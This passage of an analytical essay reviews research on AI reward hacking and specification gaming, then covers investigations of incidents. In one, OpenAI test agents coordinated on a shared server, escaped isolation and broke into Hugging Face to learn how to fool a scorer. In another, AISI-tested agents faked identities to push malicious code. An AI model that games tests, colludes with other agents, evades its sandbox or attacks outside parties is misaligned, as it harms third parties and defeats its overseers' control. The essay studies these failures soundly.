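In a follow-up experiment that helps to separate gaming from honest failure, Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set. In the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9. The agents could evidently do better once the score covered those combinations, so the original gap looks like the effect of a loophole. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely moved, which suggests that the agents found those combinations too hard to program.

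The same doubt applies to the finding about task size. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. Size accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation (reported R² = 0.21). Larger programs give an agent more opportunities to satisfy the tests without building a working system. But they also have more interacting parts, and the calculation with 95% features would predict a growing gap for that reason alone.

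A longer search didn't reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and among the worst runs it often grew. An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, shows a clearer trend. Agents tried to speed up kernels for graphics chips, and the team then checked whether a full training run got faster. The difference between the share of apparent successes and the share of real ones widened from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. However, this check can miss real improvements. If a kernel takes up 2% of the training time and an agent makes it twice as fast, training speeds up by only 1%, which measurement noise could easily hide.

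Zhao and colleagues all work at the company Weco AI, and three of the four helped write AIDE, one of the search programs they tested. They therefore have a stake in how the search methods compare. This probably did not make them lenient toward their own product, since AIDE was the program that threw away the working compiler.

They also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a reported gap of only 14.5 points, and most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs. But 150 of the 299 hidden tests weren't really held out, because they came from a public collection that the compiler's developers had used throughout, and the compiler already passed that entire collection. Without those 150, it passed about 66% of the hidden tests, and the gap roughly doubles to 31 points.

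### Do more capable models game less?

In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all the models did equally well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. Even the strongest models had some gap.

This is weak evidence about the effect of capability itself. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, which is a poor measure of the ability to write an operating system. The models also came from different companies, which train them differently, so something other than capability could explain the trend. And if the gap partly reflects honest failures rather than exploited loopholes, models that program better would tend to have smaller gaps anyway.

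Yao and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, using four sizes of one company's model. The models were given an image and a question, and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. One faulty reward depended only on the form of the reply and strongly favoured refusals, so a model could score well by refusing harmless requests. A better reward also depended on how the reply compared with a reference answer. A much larger model then judged which replies gamed the reward.

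| Parameters | Gaming with the cruder reward | Gaming with the better reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger models gamed both rewards less. With the cruder reward, almost all the improvement came by 8 billion parameters, and quadrupling the size from there gained less than one point. The judge also rated 54.9% of the largest model's replies as worse than its replies before this training. For the smallest model, a better reward reduced gaming more than a doubling in size did. The judge belongs to the same family as the models it judged, so it may share some of their blind spots, and the study has no large-scale check by human raters.

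In a harsher test, Yao and colleagues rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalised every other reply. Larger models then gamed the reward less with only one of three training algorithms. As model size rose from 2 billion to 8 billion parameters, gaming fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with DAPO, but stayed between 48% and 53% with GRPO and between 67% and 68% with RLOO.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) reports the opposite trend. It alters the tests in existing coding problems so that they contradict the written task, which means a model can pass only by violating that task. Frontier models often passed, and stronger models generally passed more often.

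This is a more precise measure than the gap in SpecBench because an honest failure cannot count as gaming. A misunderstanding still can, since a programmer who finds that the tests and the instructions conflict may sincerely conclude that the instructions are out of date. The measure also covers only how models behave when honest work cannot succeed, and most users do not deliberately set impossible tasks.

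### What reasoning training changes

Many recent models are given extra reinforcement learning to practise reasoning step by step, mostly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after such training.

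The researchers used eight settings. In one, a model has to complete several tasks and save the answers, but the file that describes one task is empty. The grading program checks only that every answer exists and has the right format, so a model can score well by inventing a summary of an article it has never seen. In another, the model sorts a user's e-mail and can hide a colleague's message that recommends a rival e-mail assistant. Because a model might skip such a message for innocent reasons, they also measured how often it hid a similar recommendation for a different product, and subtracted that rate from the rate at which it hid the rival's.

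All four models gamed more after the training, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. For example, a model that gamed 10% of the time before would game between 13% and 27% of the time after. The smallest increase came from a model that had already been trained on the written reasoning of two other models with this kind of training, so its "before" version was not really untrained. The other three increased by at least 56%. Averaged over the models, gaming rose by 301% in the programming settings and by 43% in the others, which makes sense if the behavior comes from training on programming problems.

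The models may have learned to game tasks because their training rewarded it, or training may have given them a style of reasoning that makes loopholes easier to notice. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cannot tell which, because they had no access to the training runs. Greater capability also explains part of the increase. Some of the earlier models made so little progress on the harder tasks, such as the one with the empty file, that they never got far enough to game them.

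The study also varied how long a model could reason before acting, which is a kind of search length. All six models in this comparison gamed more at the high reasoning level than at the low one, but for three of them the margins of error overlapped. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning meant less gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at either level. Longer reasoning gives a model time to find a loophole and also to decide against using it.

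The amount of gaming differed greatly between companies, with xAI's Grok 4 gaming the most of the frontier models tested and Anthropic's two Claude models the least. Explicit instructions not to use a particular exploit reduced gaming in most models but didn't eliminate it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that real users could rarely give such instructions, because they wouldn't know the exploit in advance.

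### Harder games and planted answers

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, kept the models the same and made the tasks harder. Language models played text versions of familiar games with access to a simulated file system. In the single-player games, the researchers planted a file containing the solution, a bug in the game's code, or both. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the bug let a player enter a shorter word and have the remaining letters filled in correctly. The software records whenever a model opens the solution file or uses the bug, so nobody has to interpret the model's behaviour afterwards.

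Roth and colleagues made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, and made two puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and the sliding 15-puzzle, harder in a similar way. For most of the five models and most of the games, hacking increased steadily with difficulty. Each combination of model, game and difficulty level had only ten trials, so a model that hacked in three of them could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. The trend is more convincing than any single result because it recurs across several models and games.

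In another experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier ones. They often played several games before the first hack, and after that they nearly always hacked again. A one-game test would therefore underestimate how often they hack, much as a designer who checks 50 candidates can miss what a longer search will find.

Ability and hacking were hardly linked in the twelve models tested on the full set of 21 games. If we measure ability by how often a model won the games in which it didn't hack, its correlation with the hacking rate is about 0.33, or 0.08 without the weakest model. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast won 52.3% and 50.7% of such games, but GPT-5.4 hacked in 8.5% of its runs and Grok in 28.5%. Their training presumably explains more of this difference than their ability does. The comparison is a little unfair, because a model that hacks mainly in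 hard games has its ability measured mainly on easy ones.

Planted loopholes are a good way to measure whether a model will use a loophole it finds, but they can't show whether a designer could have foreseen the loophole, because the experimenters put it there. The Wordle instructions also did not forbid reading other files, so a model that opened the solution out of curiosity counted as a hacker, as Roth and colleagues acknowledge. When the experimenters explicitly banned hacking, the models hacked less but did not stop, so misunderstanding explains at most some of the hacking.

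### How good is this evidence?

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could help an AI system escape human control, including reward hacking, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measures what it claims to measure (construct validity), whether it covers all of what it claims to measure (content validity), and whether its findings apply outside the experiment (external validity). They rated each type of validity as reasonable, needing caution, or insufficient, and decided the final ratings by majority vote.

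Only two of the 19 studies concern gaming. One is the chess experiment in which o3 and R1 tried to rewrite the position on the board. It received a "reasonable" for construct validity and a "caution" for the other two criteria. The other is a 2024 study by Carson Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. A few of the models then rewrote their own reward code without being trained to do so, in fewer than 1% of trials. This study received a "caution" for all three criteria.

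Reward hacking received a rating of "weakly plausible" based on the two studies. The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability that models will hack rewards. Uuk and colleagues also worked out that stricter raters would have lowered it to "speculative", while more generous raters would have left it unchanged.

This verdict has little bearing on the experiments described above, because Uuk and colleagues stopped looking for studies in August 2025, too early to include ImpossibleBench or any of the 2026 work, and did not select Pan's or Gao's studies. Their questions are still useful. SpecBench would probably need caution on construct validity, because its gap mixes gaming with honest failure. ImpossibleBench and the planted loopholes should do better on construct validity, since a pass or an opened file is unambiguous, but worse on external validity, because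 they create conditions that most users would try to avoid. None of the 19 studies rated well on external validity, and investigating real incidents may be the only way to address that weakness.

### Why the results differ

| What changed | Study | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Zhao and colleagues, Yao and colleagues | Gaming fell, but not to zero |
| Capability | *ImpossibleBench* | Gaming generally rose |
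| Capability | Pan and colleagues | Five of nine faulty scores did harm |
| Capability | Gao and colleagues | Little difference between two sizes |
| Training on scores | Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Gaming rose in all four pairs |
| Length of search | Gao and colleagues | The gold score rose, then fell |
| Length of search | Zhao and colleagues | The worst cases often got worse |
| Difficulty | Roth and colleagues | Gaming rose for most models and games |

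The results in the rows on training and search are fairly consistent. More optimization against a flawed score tends to help at first and then do harm, and training on problems with checkable answers seems to make models more likely to game other tasks. The results conflict mainly on the effect of capability.

Greater capability should reduce gaming only where honest work can earn the top score, which explains much of that conflict. Honest work can earn the top score in SpecBench but not in ImpossibleBench. It also couldn't under Pan's traffic score, because the average speed is always higher when a car stays on the ramp than when it merges properly. In the Riverraid task without shooting, skilful flying was itself an excellent way to score, and larger networks did more of it.

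This explanation doesn't fit every result. In Yao's study, the cruder reward favoured refusals even for harmless requests, so honest answers presumably scored lower, yet larger models still gamed the reward less. Perhaps they behaved better before this training, and the same amount of it changed them less. Gao's larger chatbot also changed less under optimization, which is consistent with that possibility.

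How far a model can get honestly depends on how hard the task is for that model. Using a stronger model is therefore similar to using an easier task, so one study's finding that gaming falls with capability is consistent with another's finding that it rises with difficulty. But a task can also be too hard to game. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, and saw more gaming on the easy problems than on the hard ones. A model has to pass all the correct tests before it gains anything by cheating on the wrong one.

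In practice, people give stronger models harder work. If a project ten times as large adds 27 points to the worst gaps in SpecBench, then a new model that cut those gaps by 20 points would still leave its users worse off once they took on projects of that size. Sceptics are right that gaming need not increase with capability on a fixed task, but this is less reassuring if tasks keep growing.

For claim (c), this means some of the older cases are better evidence about stronger systems than others. GenProg's empty list passed a test that a correct sorting program would also have passed, so a more capable optimizer might have sorted the numbers instead. In the boat race, however, circling in the lagoon scored more points than finishing the course, so a better player would have had even less reason to finish. The same is presumably true of the carbon search, since no real arrangement of atoms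 was likely to match the energy the model assigned to atoms stacked on a single point.

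## Incident investigations of AI agents

Researchers had planted or already knew about most of the loopholes in these experiments. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found several loopholes that nobody had planted, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two reports on the break-in came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report mostly explains the company's set-up and response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which also studies risks from AI.

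### The break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure skill at hacking. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Under the instructions, agents could use only that flaw. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, launched tens of thousands of agents, and meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. But they could all reach one internal server that supplied software.

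Some agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other on that server. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also reached the internet through the server and found Hugging Face users' working login credentials there. About 700 agents then took part in the attack, which reached the company's production machines and private data. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July.

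### What OpenAI had misjudged

Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw does not let anyone reach the flag. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30–40% of the target programs, though it can be hard to establish in advance. OpenAI found 198 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. If agents had been equally likely to discuss any task, that share would have been about 22%. Benchmark errors that only make a task too hard are therefore more harmful than they look, because an agent that never gives up may start looking for loopholes elsewhere.

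OpenAI had also misjudged the server. It had denied the agents direct internet access and given them the server so that they could still install software. A reader of Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) suggested that the company should "just unplug the internet", which is close to what OpenAI thought it had done. After the incident, OpenAI removed the server from these test environments, so a stricter precaution had been available.

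OpenAI's response to earlier warnings is harder to defend. By late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an earlier message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing much the same, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After the server failed on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw.

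IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) presents the case as its title suggests, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also stresses the missed signals. This criticism is well founded, and hindsight bias is a weak defence against it, because OpenAI's staff already knew on 5 July that agents in this evaluation had taken over the server. They could hardly have predicted the next flaw, but removing the server would have closed every route through it. The carbon physicists also patched one failure and then met another, but they risked only a wasted run.

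Some relevant information also did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response. OpenAI says they were not aware of the message board in early July, although the company's responders had identified it on 27 June.

### What the agents were after

According to OpenAI, the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Fortune (2026) gave a similar explanation in July, and Cotra says she assumed the same before she joined the investigation.

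Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without doing the task. They did not trust this shortcut because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

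The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. These figures are rough because an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries that agents had inserted while testing ways to fool the scorer.

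The agents attacked another company to fool a scorer that they thought would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not built any such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flag they had calculated. If the agents had known this, OpenAI might have ended up with falsely high scores but no break-in. Designers did not face this problem in the evolutionary cases. Karl Sims's creatures could respond only to the score they received, but an agent that reads about its test can also respond to rules it merely expects.

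Unclear instructions don't explain the attack either. Many agents wrote that it was out of scope, and one reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found a few agents that held back from particular steps, but none that tried to alert a person. The agents wrote as though they understood what their users meant, as Steven Pinker argued a truly intelligent system would, but this rarely changed what they did.

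### How unexpected was it?

OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents. But these conditions were linked. An agent with an impossible task has no legitimate way to finish, persistence lengthens its search, and a longer search makes it more likely to come across the messages. OpenAI's own analysis found that agents could become more likely to join the board as tasks got harder and as they reasoned for longer. Even if the three conditions had been independent and each had held in 10% of runs, all three would have coincided in one run in 1,000, or about 20 times among 20,000 agents.

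OpenAI had also rewarded this kind of behaviour in training without meaning to. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the company had trained to be persistent. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by comparing the program's outputs with those of its own version. Instead, the agent gained access to the hidden program, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task had both become more common over the training runs behind the incident. This fits the laboratory finding that reasoning training increases gaming.

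The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so size alone probably doesn't explain why it dominated the attack. OpenAI has not said how many agents it launched with each model, and more of them may simply have used the research model.

Cotra lists five things she got wrong before she saw the evidence. For example, she had expected a few agents to have escaped separately, and had not expected them to risk failing their own tasks to help one another. Hindsight bias usually makes people underreport their past surprise, so it would not explain her account, although her surprise suits her argument that the incident was a major warning. A commenter on her essay was not surprised at all. Both reactions came after the event, so they don't show what a careful engineer would have predicted in June.

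### Who wrote the accounts, and on what terms

OpenAI has an interest in presenting the incident as remote from its products. It stresses that the research model was never meant for release and that the tests lacked the safeguards its customers get. In preliminary experiments, agents attacked outside systems less than 1% as often when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its coding product. OpenAI may well be right, but checking its claims was outside the scope of the independent investigation.

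The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They spent six days at the company. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) drew attention to the narrow date range. The agreed questions also left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. The investigation therefore provides independent evidence about the agents, but we still rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of its mistakes.

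Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report blamed OpenAI for the terms and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR would want to ask with more time, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

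Some commentators wondered whether the recent incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That is hard to believe in the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had recognised its own part in it, and OpenAI's report describes several embarrassing failures.

### Ten runs out of 122

Neither report gives a useful failure rate. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board when the attack began joined in, but that figure excludes agents that never found the board. The 1,200 agents on the board would be 6% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000, and a smaller share if it launched more.

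*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, while the institute was testing them on a hacking challenge. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters against hacking.

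AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Two of the actions came from one run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine runs must have involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
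| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 5–14% |

The overall 8% depends on which models AISI included and how often it ran each one. The ranges are also too narrow because they assume independent runs. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity.

The 8% rate applies best to similar tests of the same models. It doesn't apply to ordinary use, where the filters are on, and it isn't a general rate of specification gaming, because AISI counted only actions on the live internet. If the rate held in similar tests and the runs were independent, an evaluator who did ten runs would have a 57% chance of at least one such incident. That is high enough to justify watching the runs live, which AISI was not doing.

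AISI attributes the behaviour partly to its set-up and partly to the agents. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. But in other runs, agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI says it had not anticipated behaviour this severe, and that it had accepted open internet access for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

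The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), presumably after the spirits that grant wishes too literally. The comparison suits AISI's case better than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's agents had explicit instructions to use only the specified flaw. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) focuses on the evaluators instead, writing that AISI "accidentally attacked other companies".

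AISI also has a stake in its own account of the incident. It says it exists to uncover precisely this kind of behaviour, but it learned of the incident from a general security alert about unusual network traffic, not from the evaluation itself.

### When cheating counts as success

AISI's result gives a different impression depending on whether we count 19 actions, ten runs or one main line of activity. METR faced a similar choice in June 2026, when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

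| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR calls none of them robust. The result depends on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if we discard the cheating runs (three out of six), and 70% if cheating counts as success. These rates put the task beyond the model's horizon, exactly on it and within it, respectively.

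How to score runs in which a model cheated depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A customer who wants finished work should count cheating as failure. Someone designing a secure test may care more about everything the model managed to do, including the cheating. If the model cheats mostly when it can't succeed honestly, discarding those runs removes likely failures and makes the model look better than it is.

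### Carelessness at several organisations

Anthropic also disclosed incidents in July, as did Meta in August and Google in September, and all three stressed misconfiguration. Developers have a reason to prefer that explanation, because they can correct a configuration without admitting that anything is wrong with their models. Evaluators such as METR and AISI have some interest in stressing the model's behaviour instead, since alarming behaviour is a reason to employ evaluators.

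AISI says that its choices about internet access and filters were common practice. If evaluators copy one another's methods, they will make the same mistakes. Similar faults at five organisations would then be much weaker evidence than five independent faults, either that nobody could have foreseen the problem or that carelessness is widespread.

OpenAI and AISI made slightly different mistakes. OpenAI tried to keep its agents off the internet and failed, while AISI gave its agents access. A careful engineer could have prevented AISI's incident by restricting that access, without having to foresee the fake identities or malicious code. There had also been a public warning on 21 July, four days before AISI's agents began to misbehave, when OpenAI announced that its own agents were behind the Hugging Face intrusion. That left AISI little time to change its testing programme, but enough time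 to pause it.

In both cases, people had chosen precautions for weaker agents and did not revise them in time. This partly supports the sceptic's claim (b), because a careful engineer could have asked whether the old precautions were still adequate. But it counts against claim (c), because precautions that seem adequate for one generation of models may fail with the next. Kapoor and Narayanan's more recent position is similar. The comparison with earlier models is still uncertain, because AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour and may find that older models did the same things unnoticed.
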